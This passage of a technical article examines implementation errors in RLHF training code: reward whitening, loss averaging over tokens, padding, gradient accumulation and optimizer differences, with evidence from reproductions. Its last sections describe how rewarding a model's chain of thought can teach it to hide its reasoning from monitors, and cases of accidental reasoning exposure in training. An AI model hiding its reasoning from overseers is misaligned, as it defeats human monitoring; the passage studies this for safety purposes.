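which shrinks the score of 2 to 0.54 and gives every token a bonus of 0.027. In score points, each additional token would now earn 0.10, or more than 5 points over 53 tokens. The change would reverse the length effect and make it larger than the score itself.

### Why the value model can't remove the constant

*The embarrassing redundancy of reward whitening and reward normalization in PPO* (2023), a blog post, argues that both techniques are unnecessary. On normalizing the score, it reaches the same conclusion as the table at the start of this section, that a change of scale is equivalent to a change in β. (Its formula for the new β is upside down. Halving the scores requires halving β to keep the same optimum, whereas the formula as printed would double it.)

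In the post's argument, reward whitening multiplies each reward by a number w and adds a constant c, so it multiplies the return (the sum of the rewards from a token onward) by w and adds another constant. If the value model's predictions change in the same way, the added constants cancel and each advantage is multiplied by w. Advantage whitening then removes w.

The argument works when all answers have the same length. Otherwise the amount added to the return is c times the number of tokens still to come. A footnote in the post acknowledges this and suggests that the value model could learn to predict roughly how many tokens the policy will write.

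Even a perfect prediction doesn't remove the effect, because the policy chooses when to stop. The value model can subtract only the expected number of remaining tokens. With λ = 1, that leaves

new advantage = w × old advantage + c × (remaining tokens − expected remaining tokens).

If c is −0.10 and an answer ends ten tokens sooner than expected, the second term adds 1.0 to the advantage of the token where the answer stopped instead of continuing. PPO then makes stopping there more likely. A better value model reduces the noise in this signal but not its size.

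### The 2024 comparison

Huang and colleagues trained their summarization models with and without reward whitening, at all three model sizes. With whitening, the summaries were shorter, and GPT-3.5 preferred them to the human-written ones less often. But when they compared summaries of similar length, the two versions did about equally well.

The paper reports the shorter summaries but does not derive them from the whitening formula. They are consistent with the formula if the average reward was positive for much of the run. The final policies' scores suggest that it was, since they are typically around 3 in the paper's printed examples, and the KL penalty is usually too small to make the total negative.

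The formula also implies that whitening should favor longer answers at the start of training, when SFT summaries tend to score below zero, and shorter ones once the average reward turns positive. The paper compares finished models, so it doesn't show whether the length of summaries followed this path.

Slower learning could also explain part of the result. Whitening can make the returns several times larger than the scores, while the value model starts as a copy of the reward model and so predicts on the old scale. The 0.2 limit on how far each update can move the value predictions would also be tighter relative to the new returns. PPO made summaries longer than the SFT model's and raised their win rate, so a policy that had learned less would produce shorter summaries and win less often.

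The comparison at equal length counts against this explanation. PPO models beat SFT models at every length, so a policy stuck partway between them should do worse than a fully trained one at the same length, but the policy trained with whitening didn't. However, the main plot for this comparison shows a single random seed at the largest model size, so a small difference in quality could have gone unnoticed.

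It is also unclear how the code handles padding. The printed function takes no mask, so it would add c at padding positions too unless other code removed it. If the advantage calculation ran across the padding, short answers would receive part of the constant after their EOS token. With λ = 0.95 and value predictions of zero at the padding positions, 30 of these positions would contribute 14.9c to the advantage at EOS. A 23-token answer would receive about 38c in total and a 53-token answer 53c, so about half of the length effect would remain, whereas at λ = 1 the effect would disappear.

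A more direct test would compare three runs that differ only in whitening: one with OpenAI's function, one that only divides rewards by s, and one without reward whitening. If the constant causes the shorter summaries, only the first run should produce them.

### Why the same shift is nearly harmless in advantages

Whitening the advantages subtracts their mean without adding it back, which also shifts every token's advantage by the same constant. This shift affects each token only once, whereas a constant shift in the rewards accumulates because a token's return includes the rewards of all later tokens.

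Suppose the policy must either emit EOS now or write one more word and then emit EOS, and neither choice earns any reward. Adding −0.1 to every reward gives stopping a return of −0.1 and continuing a return of −0.2, so the policy learns to stop. Adding −0.1 to every advantage instead shifts both options equally, which, like a baseline, doesn't change the policy gradient on average. The EOS after the extra word also gets −0.1, but its probability can't change because it is the only option at that point.

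This cancellation works for answers of any length, because whether a position exists depends only on the earlier tokens, and given those tokens the constant is the same for every possible next token. However, three conditions must hold.

The effect of subtracting the mean cancels only if the loss covers every token the policy can choose, including EOS. A token's weight in the loss must also not depend on what comes after it, because otherwise the subtraction no longer pushes equally on every possible token at a position. PPO's probability ratio keeps the cancellation exact after the first update on a batch, but only until clipping removes some of the tokens. Subtracting the mean can also change the sign of an advantage, and therefore which clipping limit applies.

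In the weather example, the mean of the four advantages is 0.51. Whitening this one answer changes the advantage of "and" from 0.67 to 0.37 and that of EOS from −0.23 to −1.72. A real batch contains thousands of tokens, so a single answer has little influence on the mean subtracted from its advantages. With n independent answers of equal length, subtracting the mean multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/n and leaves its direction unchanged.

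Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same positive number. This doesn't move the optimum, but it can make the policy fluctuate late in training. If the policy is almost optimal and the remaining advantages are mostly noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, whitening makes them 100 times as large. The small constant 10⁻⁸ is added to the variance, so it has little effect until the standard deviation is close to 0.0001. Decaying the learning rate limits these fluctuations.

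*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* cites an earlier study of PPO outside language models that found no significant improvement from advantage whitening. This is consistent with the algebra, in which whitening changes the step size but not what the policy optimizes.

The code must compute the value model's targets from the unwhitened advantages, as verl does. In the weather example, using the whitened advantages would change the targets from 1.80, 1.87, 1.90 and 1.97 to 1.67, 1.57, 1.78 and 0.48. The value model would then learn to predict a return of about 0.5 just before EOS, although ending the answer there yields 1.97. When λ is below 1, this mistake can move the optimum.

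### Padding in the statistics

A correct mean and standard deviation cover only the answer's tokens. The table shows what happens to the advantages in the weather example if the code also counts the two zeros in the padding:

| | Sunny | and | warm | EOS | pad | pad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| Whitened over the answer | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.68 | −1.72 | – | – |
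| Whitened over all six | 1.07 | 0.78 | 1.08 | −1.34 | −0.80 | −0.80 |

Including padding in the whitening statistics shifts the real tokens' advantages by a constant and changes their scale, which is mostly harmless for the reasons above. The scale then depends on how much padding the batch contains. If half the positions are padding and the real advantages average zero, the standard deviation is about 30% too low, and the whitened advantages are about 40% too large.

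The padding positions are a greater danger. Their advantages were zero, so a loss without a mask would have ignored them. After whitening, their advantages are −0.80, and the same loss would train the policy on tokens it didn't choose. The code therefore has to apply the mask again after whitening, either to the advantages or in the loss. verl's function for REINFORCE++, a method without a value model, does this by multiplying the whitened advantages by the mask.

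Padding also changes the length effect of reward whitening. For a 23-token answer with a score of 2, whitening over the real tokens imposes a penalty of 0.051 score points per token. Including 30 padding zeros in the statistics lowers the mean and the standard deviation, and the penalty falls to 0.027. The padding makes the error smaller in this example, but it also makes the error depend on the width of the array.

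### Statistics per device or minibatch

Large runs split each batch across several devices, and code that whitens separately on each device uses different statistics on each. For example, if two devices each hold a 53-token answer, one with a score of 2 and the other with a score of −2, whitening each reward array on its own device shifts every token's reward by −0.10 in the first answer and +0.10 in the second. Whitening the arrays together shifts neither, because their combined mean is zero.

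With a single answer per device, whitening also erases the size of the score. If the KL terms are zero, the standard deviation is proportional to the size of the score, so dividing by it turns scores of 0.2 and 2 into the same number, 7.35, and preserves only the sign.

Whitening advantages on each device does less harm, but it loses information when the groups are very small. If a device holds just two advantages, they become −1 and +1 however close together they were. Advantages of 1 and 2 would give the same result as −2 and −1, even though the actions in the first pair did better than expected and those in the second did worse. GRPO uses even narrower groups, dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's scores. *OpenRLHF* avoids the problem by computing the normalization statistics across all devices.

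The same issue arises within one device when a batch is split into minibatches. OpenAI's code whitens rewards and advantages each time it processes a minibatch, so if the batch is reshuffled before each pass, the same answer can have different rewards in different passes. In OpenAI's own runs, each batch formed a single minibatch, so the statistics didn't change between passes. Huang and colleagues point out that the code can then whiten once and reuse the result. A port that does this with several minibatches no longer matches the original.

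### Variance in TensorFlow and PyTorch

TensorFlow's function for the mean and variance divides the sum of squared differences from the mean by n, the number of values. PyTorch's variance function divides by n − 1 by default. The blog post by Huang and colleagues compares them on nine rewards from 1.2 to 2.0. The variance is 0.0667 in TensorFlow and 0.0750 in PyTorch, so the smallest reward after whitening is 0.051 with TensorFlow and 0.139 with PyTorch. Setting `unbiased=False` in PyTorch removes the difference.

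The difference usually has a negligible effect on training. The two standard deviations differ by a factor of √(n/(n − 1)), where n is the number of values. This is a difference of 0.002% for a batch of 1,024 answers with 24 tokens each (24,576 values), 6% for nine values, and 41% for two. With one value, PyTorch's default divides by zero and returns "not a number", which can spread through the whole update. The main reason to match the setting is to compare a port with the original number by number, since a known mismatch in the variance could hide a real error of similar size.

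## Averaging the loss over tokens and answers

Once every token has an advantage, the code combines the losses of thousands of tokens into one number. The policy gradient for one answer is a sum over its tokens:

Σₜ Aₜ × ∇log π(token t).

The stated objective sums the loss over each answer's tokens, then averages over answers. Most code instead divides by the number of tokens, because a masked average is the usual way to skip padding, so the divisor depends on how long the answers are.

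### Three divisors

Take a batch with one answer of 10 tokens and one of 100, and a generation limit of 200 tokens.

| Rule | Divisor | Weight per token, 10-token answer | Weight per token, 100-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average within each answer, then across answers | 2 × the answer's length | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Average over all tokens in the batch | 110 | 0.0091 | 0.0091 |
| Divide by a fixed constant | 2 × 200 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

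Per-answer averaging gives both answers the same total weight, so each token in the short answer counts ten times as much as a token in the long one. GRPO originally used this rule, and so does the PPO example in Lambert's lecture. The other two rules give tokens the same relative weights as summing the loss.

Token averaging still divides by a total token count that changes from batch to batch. If the next batch had answers of 10 and 20 tokens, each token would count 3.7 times as much as in this one. In a batch of a thousand answers, the total hardly depends on any single answer, so little bias remains. The bias is larger when the code averages separately over each prompt's answers, as the formula in *DAPO* does, because each token then counts for less if its prompt has long answers.

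Token averaging gives long answers a larger share of the gradient. Lambert and *What Broke & Why* both warn that this can encourage long answers, but it also pushes the policy away from a long answer more strongly when the answer is bad. The plain sum over tokens, which is the correct gradient, also gives long answers a larger share.

### What per-answer averaging rewards

In GRPO every token of an answer has the same advantage, A. Dividing by the length therefore gives the same update as using the plain sum with an advantage of A/length:

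| Answer | Advantage | After dividing by length |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 10 tokens | 1 | 0.1 |
| Good, 100 tokens | 1 | 0.01 |
| Bad, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 |
| Bad, 10 tokens | −1 | −0.1 |

Training weights each token in the short answer ten times as heavily as each token in the long one, both when it reinforces good answers and when it punishes bad ones.

This is not a general preference for either length. Suppose the first word determines whether the answer will have 10 or 100 tokens, and both kinds are correct with probability p. Relative to the group mean, correct answers have an advantage of 1 − p and wrong ones −p. The average push on either first word is

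[ p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p ] / length = 0.

The bias appears later, once the text so far determines whether the answer will be right. After an unrecoverable mistake, every continuation has a negative advantage. Training favors the longest continuations in that case and the shortest ones after a correct solution.

PPO's value model can weaken this effect. If it predicts a low reward once the mistake appears, the remaining tokens have advantages near zero. An inaccurate value model creates a separate length bias. Its errors normally cancel when they depend only on the text so far, but here they don't, because a token's weight also depends on how much text follows. Predictions that are too low make advantages positive and favor short answers, while predictions that are too high favor long ones.

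With the KL penalty in the reward, per-answer averaging passes the test from the first section. Every advantage is zero at π*, so the token weights don't matter there, but they do affect the path to π* and the compromise training reaches if the model can't do equally well on every prompt. Without a KL penalty, many policies can be optimal, and the weights help determine which one training finds.

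When the KL estimate is in the loss, dividing each answer's loss by its length moves the optimum, even if the estimate's gradient is correct. At π*, the score and KL terms add up to the same negative number for every answer. In the plain sum, the effects of these equal numbers cancel. Dividing them by length penalizes short answers more, so the policy writes longer answers than π* would.

Averaging the KL over an answer's tokens before subtracting it from the reward is a more direct error. At β = 0.05, a total KL of 5 nats should lower the reward by 0.25 points, whatever the answer's length. Averaging reduces the penalty to 0.025 for a 10-token answer and 0.0025 for a 100-token one, so the policy can shrink it by writing more. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), which penalizes divergence from a teacher model, recommends averaging because a summed penalty grows with length and can favor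 short outputs. Averaging is a reasonable design choice, but it replaces the KL between whole answers with a different penalty.

### The evidence from Dr. GRPO

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, with GRPO directly from a base model, and its answers grew longer during training. Many people took this as a sign that its reasoning was improving. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) argues that the length bias may explain part of the increase in length.

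They also examined PPO code in five open projects (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) and list all five as biased because the code normalizes the loss by response length. They note that this mismatch with the PPO formula existed before GRPO. They guess it came from pretraining, where every sequence fills a context of fixed length, so taking the mean divides by a constant. The list only marks each project as biased or not, so it doesn't distinguish per-answer averaging from token averaging, which has a much smaller bias. verl's policy loss now averages over tokens by default.

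The correction, called Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant such as the generation limit and drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each prompt's scores. Liu and colleagues compared it with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using mathematics problems and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. Answers grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. When the reward was improving only slowly, answers kept growing under GRPO, but Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO maintained accuracy, and its wrong answers were substantially shorter. Answers also grew less under Dr. GRPO in a comparison on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

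The paper changes both divisors together and shows these results as curves, so the results don't isolate the size of the length effect. Its best-known number, 43.3% on AIME 2024 with a 7-billion-parameter model, comes from a complete training recipe with no matching GRPO run for comparison.

Another measurement in the paper fits the length-bias explanation less well. The table gives the average answer length in characters on 500 mathematics questions, excluding answers that were cut off.

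| | Correct | Wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base, before training | 621 | 1,039 | 1.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 4,965 | 8,206 | 1.65 |

Correct and wrong answers both became about eight times as long, but the bias should lengthen wrong ones more. The comparison is imperfect because the questions that the trained model still gets wrong are probably harder, and the longest wrong answers may have been cut off. Still, it suggests that most of the growth in R1-Zero's answer length had another cause.

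### Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation

The second divisor that Dr. GRPO removes, the standard deviation of the scores for a prompt's answers, changes how much weight each prompt gets. If answers score 0 or 1 and are correct with probability p, this standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it multiplies the update by 2 at p = 0.5, by 3.3 at p = 0.1 or 0.9, and by 10 at p = 0.01 or 0.99. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias because it gives very easy and very hard questions more weight. Whitening advantages over the whole batch doesn't have this effect, since every prompt shares one divisor.

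Even with the extra weight, extreme prompts get smaller gradients than balanced ones. For a simple choice between a right and a wrong answer, the unscaled gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), so the gradient at p = 0.9 is 36% of the gradient at p = 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation raises this to 60%. If the KL term is in the loss, the division doesn't scale it, so the effective β also varies, from 0.5β at p = 0.5 to 0.3β at p = 0.9.

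A learned reward model could make the problem worse, because it can give equally good answers slightly different scores. If one prompt's scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 and another's have 2, dividing by the standard deviation weights the first prompt's score differences 40 times as heavily as the second's. Differences that may be only noise then produce advantages as large as those from real differences in quality.

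Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation offers two alternatives. Users can turn the scaling off, which makes the size of updates depend on the scale of the raw rewards. They can also subtract each prompt's mean reward but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which *Part I* found more robust.

### DAPO and later comparisons

DAPO, published four days before Liu and colleagues' paper, keeps the per-prompt standard deviation but replaces per-answer averaging with token averaging. It argues that per-answer averaging gives tokens in long answers too little weight, so the model struggles to learn reasoning patterns from good ones and is punished too little for gibberish or repetition in bad ones. With per-answer averaging, both entropy and answer length rose in an unhealthy way.

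Adding token averaging raised accuracy on AIME 2024 only slightly, from 41% to 42%. DAPO credits it mainly with steadier training and healthier growth in answer length. The run already included DAPO's separate penalty for overlong answers, which may have left less for token averaging to correct.

*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules within DAPO's algorithm on two models and two sets of mathematics problems. It also tested its own rule, which averages the loss over the tokens of above-average and below-average answers separately, then weights each group by its number of answers. The table shows average accuracy over six benchmarks, at its peak and at the end of training.

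| Model and training set | Per answer | All tokens | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8 / 34.5 | 36.0 / 33.6 | 36.3 / 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1 / 31.7 | 35.4 / 32.9 | 34.2 / 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5 / 44.8 | 48.8 / 43.6 | 49.3 / 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 / 46.1 | 48.4 / 43.5 | 48.8 / 46.4 |

Peak accuracy with per-answer and token averaging never differed by more than 1.4 points, and neither was consistently better. Token averaging had the lowest final accuracy in three of the four settings. Huang, Zeng and colleagues conclude that token averaging suits runs in which answer lengths vary widely, and that per-answer averaging suits runs in which wrong answers are much longer than correct ones.

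They attribute the instability to a bias in token averaging, which gives wrong answers more total weight when they are longer. As evidence, they show that the policy loss drifts far above zero. The difference in length is enough to produce such a loss. For example, a correct 10-token answer with an advantage of 1 and a wrong 100-token answer with an advantage of −1 give a loss of −(10 − 100)/110 = 0.82. But a nonzero loss doesn't mean that the gradient is wrong, and summing over tokens without averaging also weights the two answers 10 to 100. The instability more likely comes from noise, or from the way large negative updates interact with clipping.

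With one correct and one wrong answer, the balanced rule gives the same weights as per-answer averaging, so it also penalizes long wrong answers lightly. It still had the best final accuracy in three settings, so the rule closest to the stated objective is not always the most stable. The comparison did not include dividing the loss by a fixed constant.

Results from other tasks are also mixed. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) found no clear gain from Dr. GRPO over GRPO and did not determine why. In *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026), token averaging converged faster and had fewer spikes in the loss, but per-answer averaging was only slightly worse. *Learning When to Think* (2026) trains a model to choose between brief and long reasoning, and uses token averaging so that the long mode, which handles the hardest problems,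 doesn't get weaker gradients.

None of these comparisons measures the bias in RLHF on short summaries, where it is probably smaller because lengths vary less and PPO has a value model.

### Padding in the divisor

Suppose the code sets the loss at padding positions to zero but then averages over the whole array. If the array always has the same width, this is the fixed-constant rule and does no harm. If the code pads each batch only to its longest answer, one long answer reduces the weight of every token in that batch.

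In verl, the function that divides the loss by a constant uses the width of the mask unless the user sets the constant, and that width can vary if the padding does. The documentation recommends setting a constant to keep the normalization consistent. Switching to this rule doesn't remove the division by the standard deviation. verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* page lists a separate setting for that, and its instructions for Dr. GRPO also include turning off the KL loss.

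Dividing two loss terms by different counts is worse, because it changes the objective. The two-answer batch, padded to 100 columns, has 200 positions but only 110 real tokens. If the code divides the policy loss by 200 and a KL loss by 110, the KL penalty is 1.8 times as strong as intended relative to the policy loss. The error grows with the amount of padding.

### Gradient accumulation

When a batch doesn't fit in memory, the code splits it into micro-batches, adds up their gradients and then updates the weights once. This should give the same result as processing the whole batch together, but it doesn't if the code averages the loss over the tokens in each micro-batch and then averages those results.

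When the 10-token and 100-token answers are in separate micro-batches, each token in the shorter answer gets a weight of 0.05 and each token in the longer one gets 0.005, the same as under per-answer averaging. A run set to use token averaging can therefore have the length bias that the setting was meant to remove. Changing the micro-batch size to save memory also changes the weights. Grouping answers of similar length to reduce padding makes the token counts of micro-batches differ more.

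The same error was common in supervised training. In *Bugs in LLM Training*, Daniel and Michael Han (2024) split an effective batch of 16 in different ways and found that more accumulation steps gave a higher training loss. The loss curves matched once they removed the divisor. Accumulating in 32-bit precision didn't help, which is evidence against rounding, the cause some people had suggested. The Hans credit the error's discovery to a 2021 report and its rediscovery to Benjamin Marie in October 2024.

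The proof that the faulty loss is always higher assumes that every sequence has the same total loss. If every token had the same loss instead, the two calculations would give the same result. In PPO, token losses can be positive or negative, so the error can raise or lower the logged loss.

The fix is to count the tokens in all the micro-batches, then divide the summed token losses by that total, as Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) describes. With several devices, the count has to cover all of them, and verl's function raises an error if the caller doesn't supply it. On one device, the function defaults to the current micro-batch's count, so a caller that omits the total and averages the results will reproduce the bug without a warning. Dividing by a fixed constant avoids the problem as long as the code also divides by the number of answers in the full batch.

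## How reimplementations found these errors, and how to test for them

Developers found many of the errors described so far by rebuilding a working system and getting different results. Two correct PPO runs can also differ quite a lot by chance, so the comparison has to separate errors from randomness. The 2023 reproduction of OpenAI's first RLHF code did this by training both programs on the same recorded data.

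### Replaying OpenAI's data

Huang and colleagues began by getting OpenAI's 2019 code to run again. It needs an old version of TensorFlow and eight V100 GPUs with 32 GB of memory each. Amazon rents a machine with these GPUs for about $31 an hour. Some of OpenAI's datasets were corrupted or lost, so the team substituted similar ones.

They recorded the prompts, answers and rewards from the original program, fed them into their PyTorch version, and compared the two programs' metrics over the first two epochs of updates. Without the recording, each program would sample its own answers and soon be training on different text. With identical data, both should take almost the same steps, so a clear discrepancy must come from the code that turns answers into updates.

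Replay can't test the new code for sampling and scoring, because the recording supplies the answers and rewards. A minimum length or a score read at the wrong token would therefore go unnoticed. Huang and colleagues covered part of this gap by comparing the models' raw outputs on a padded example and by comparing learning curves. On the sentiment and descriptiveness tasks, the finished version's curves were nearly identical to OpenAI's.

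### The Adam difference

With PyTorch's standard Adam optimizer, the replayed metrics didn't match:

| After two epochs | OpenAI's TensorFlow code | PyTorch's Adam | PyTorch with TensorFlow's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL from the policy before the updates | 0.00037 | 0.0024 | 0.00037 |
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

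For each weight, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient, m, and of its square, v. Both start at zero and are too small at first, so at step t Adam divides m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ, where β₁ and β₂ are the averages' decay rates and are unrelated to the KL weight β. It then moves the weight in proportion to m/√v, with a small constant ε added to the denominator to avoid dividing by a number near zero.

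PyTorch adds ε to the corrected √v, while TensorFlow adds it to the uncorrected one. With everything else in the two formulas made equal, the denominators are

PyTorch: √v + ε√(1 − β₂ᵗ)

TensorFlow: √v + ε.

With the usual β₂ of 0.999, the extra factor is 0.03 at the first step and 0.8 at step 1,000. PyTorch's constant therefore starts about 30 times smaller than TensorFlow's, which matters most for weights with tiny gradients. At the first step with ε = 10⁻⁵, a weight with a gradient of 0.01 moves by 1.00 times the learning rate in PyTorch and 0.97 times in TensorFlow. A weight with a gradient of 10⁻⁵ moves by 0.50 times the learning rate in PyTorch and 0.03 times in TensorFlow.

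Huang and colleagues found that the two optimizers performed about equally well on GPT-2, but PyTorch's version caused larger spikes in the score and the KL on GPT-2 XL. They don't explain in their blog post why the larger model was more sensitive, but smaller gradients per weight would have this effect.

The optimizer changes how training proceeds but not the stated objective. Huang and colleagues also suggest that the aggressive updates might explain the negative KL values others had reported, but this seems unlikely because fast updates alone can't make the average log-ratio clearly negative.

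### The 2024 reproduction

Huang and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for their 2024 reproduction of OpenAI's summarization system, using four random seeds for each size. They used one learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁶, for supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling and PPO, whereas OpenAI had tuned each stage separately. This made tuning less likely to hide a mistake.

Larger models did better at every stage:

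| | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on human comparisons | 62.8% | 66.9% | 68.9% |
| Reward model's agreement with GPT-3.5 | about 40% | 72.6% | 76.7% |

GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9B policy's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8B and 6.9B policies also beat OpenAI's released 1.3B model. These results match the trends in OpenAI's paper, which is good evidence that the pipeline works as a whole. They don't rule out a small error in one of its steps, since such an error might barely affect performance.

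Two of the four 1B runs failed as described in the first section, with the objective rising while the summaries got worse. At β = 0.05, their KL values of about 50 and 85 subtracted 2.5 and 4.25 points from the reward, so their scores must have risen by more than that. The reward model is the likely cause, since at this size it agreed with GPT-3.5 less than half the time. A team that trained only one seed would have had an even chance of seeing a failed run.

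### What a rising reward can hide

A rising reward therefore doesn't show that the policy is improving or that the code is correct. For their 2023 reproduction, Huang and colleagues also tried OpenAI's original summarization task. The reward went up, but the policy didn't learn to copy sentences from the article as OpenAI's had, and its samples showed overfitting. One run took almost four days and cost nearly $3,000 in machine time, and they left the task out of the reproduction. *What Broke & Why* mentions a run with program-checked rewards in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

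In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) measured how often reward curves reveal a fault. They trained PPO on four simulated control tasks and corrupted the data passing between the simulator and the training code, for example by replacing rewards with zeros, repeating old observations or reporting false episode endings.

Requiring a minimum gain in reward caught at most 10% of faulty runs when the fault affected no more than 10% of values, and between 33% and 48%, depending on the task, when it affected every value. Most RLHF coding errors affect every answer, so the second range is the closer comparison. In one task the best possible return is zero, so replacing every reward with zero produced a perfect result in the log, while the policies' actual scores were between −1,196 and −1,639.

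Many of the faults that escaped detection did little harm. Of 728 faulty runs that passed both of the study's curve checks, 723 produced policies no more than three standard deviations worse than fault-free ones. But these tasks have exact, frequent rewards, whereas a learned reward model gives a policy more ways to score well while getting worse.

Comparing records worked much better. Gou and Lu logged every observation, action and reward on both sides of the boundary and compared the logs step by step. This caught all 585 faulty runs that had such logs, without a false alarm, and added a median of 3% to training time on one task. An RLHF program could log each answer's tokens and score where it produces them and again where PPO reads them. That would reveal a score attached to the wrong answer, but not a score read at the wrong token, because both logs would contain the same wrong number.

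### Papers that differ from their code

A reimplementation based only on a paper may differ from the system that produced the paper's results. In their 2020 summarization paper, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI write that they drew the initial weights of the reward model's output layer from N(0, 1/(d + 1)), where d is the model's width. Huang and colleagues found N(0, 1/√(d + 1)) in the code and call the paper's version a typo.

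The two may agree, since the second parameter of N is often the variance, and a variance of 1/(d + 1) is a standard deviation of 1/√(d + 1). But if a programmer read the paper's number as a standard deviation, then for d = 2,048 the initial weights would be 45 times too small. This mistake would affect the start of the reward model's training, but not its training objective.

Papers also leave out details. OpenAI trained its summarization policy on a million answers, but the dataset contains only 116,722 posts. Huang and colleagues inferred that the code goes through the posts about 8.6 times and reshuffles them after each pass.

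A faithful copy of the code also copies the original's bugs. In the 2019 code, each of the eight GPU processes samples answers with its own random seed, but they all shuffle the prompts with the same seed. Huang and colleagues suspect this is a bug. If every process reads the shuffled list from the top, a batch of 1,024 answers covers only 128 different prompts. But if each process takes a different part of the list, the shared seed is harmless and may even be necessary.

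Repeated prompts would make the updates noisier without changing the objective. A port that copied this fault would still match OpenAI's learning curves. A copied detail can also become an error in a new setting. For example, OpenAI's reward whitening was harmless when answers had a fixed length, but it favors certain lengths when answers can stop early.

### Comparing independent programs

Programs with little shared code are less likely to have the same bugs. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) compared the same supervised fine-tuning in OpenRLHF and verl and traced the difference in results to two bugs. One was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. When it kept the optimizer in CPU memory, only the first micro-batch's gradient reached the optimizer. The other was in OpenRLHF, which averaged the loss within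 each micro-batch, the error described in the previous section.

| Version | Average over six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| Optimizer fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| verl | 53.8 |

Both bugs affected the training metrics, but the effects were recognizable only by comparison with a second implementation. The DeepSpeed bug made gradients too small and shifted the training loss, while the averaging bug made the loss more variable. Several papers had reported that new methods beat ordinary fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, but these bugs had weakened their baselines. With the bugs fixed, the ordinary method beat the best of the new methods by 3.8 points on mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

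The DeepSpeed bug dates from September 2024 and also affected TRL users with the same settings. The experiments used supervised training, but a PPO run that accumulated gradients this way would also lose gradients.

Independent programs can also disagree for reasons other than bugs. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared five implementations of PPO on 56 games. Three reached superhuman performance in half of their trials and the other two in less than 15%, mainly because of differences in the code. When the researchers repeated an earlier study with another implementation of a different algorithm, two of its three outcomes reversed.

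Such a comparison shows that programs differ, but not which one is right. Comparing final performance also takes a lot of compute. This study used about 10,000 GPU-hours, whereas a replay needs only a few updates.

### Tests and bug reports in the libraries

Library maintainers often merge new methods before resolving every concern about them. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) examined seven libraries, including TRL, OpenRLHF and verl. Of 88 merged code changes that added recent methods, 39 had drawn concerns about tests or documentation, and 41 still had an open concern of some kind when maintainers merged them.

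Users rarely report the symptoms. Pan found 48 reports of training failures among 7,075 public threads opened since January 2025, and 23 of the 48 described a collapse without naming a cause. The low count doesn't show that errors are rare, since people can't report a failure they haven't noticed.

Developers who judge a fix by its benchmark results can also reject a correct one. In June 2025, a developer of NVIDIA's NeMo RL added the corrected KL gradient from Tang and Munos as an option, then withdrew it because experiments showed no gain. A year later, another fix made the corrected gradient standard for every run with a KL penalty. The earlier experiments showed that a wrong KL gradient may make little difference while the policy stays close to the reference model.

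### Reward code that receives the wrong text

Some errors are in the input to the reward function. Many current models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before answering. Developers may want to reward only the answer, because rewarding the reasoning can teach a model to hide what it is doing.

Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6. In the affected episodes, the effective objective could depend on how the reasoning looked as well as on the answer.

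OpenAI disclosed similar accidents in some runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, concluded that this evidence removed about 80% of the added concern about deploying these models.

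Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random examples of the exact input to the reward function. This has only about a 0.02% chance of missing an error that affects 8% of inputs, but a 99% chance of missing one that affects 0.01%. Rare errors need an automatic test, such as changing only the reasoning and checking whether the reward changes.

### Checks before the first update

Padding can be tested the same way, by scoring an answer alone and then again in a batch with longer ones, with padding on either side. The scores and log-probabilities should agree up to rounding. The largest difference is more informative than the average, because averaging cancels errors of opposite sign.

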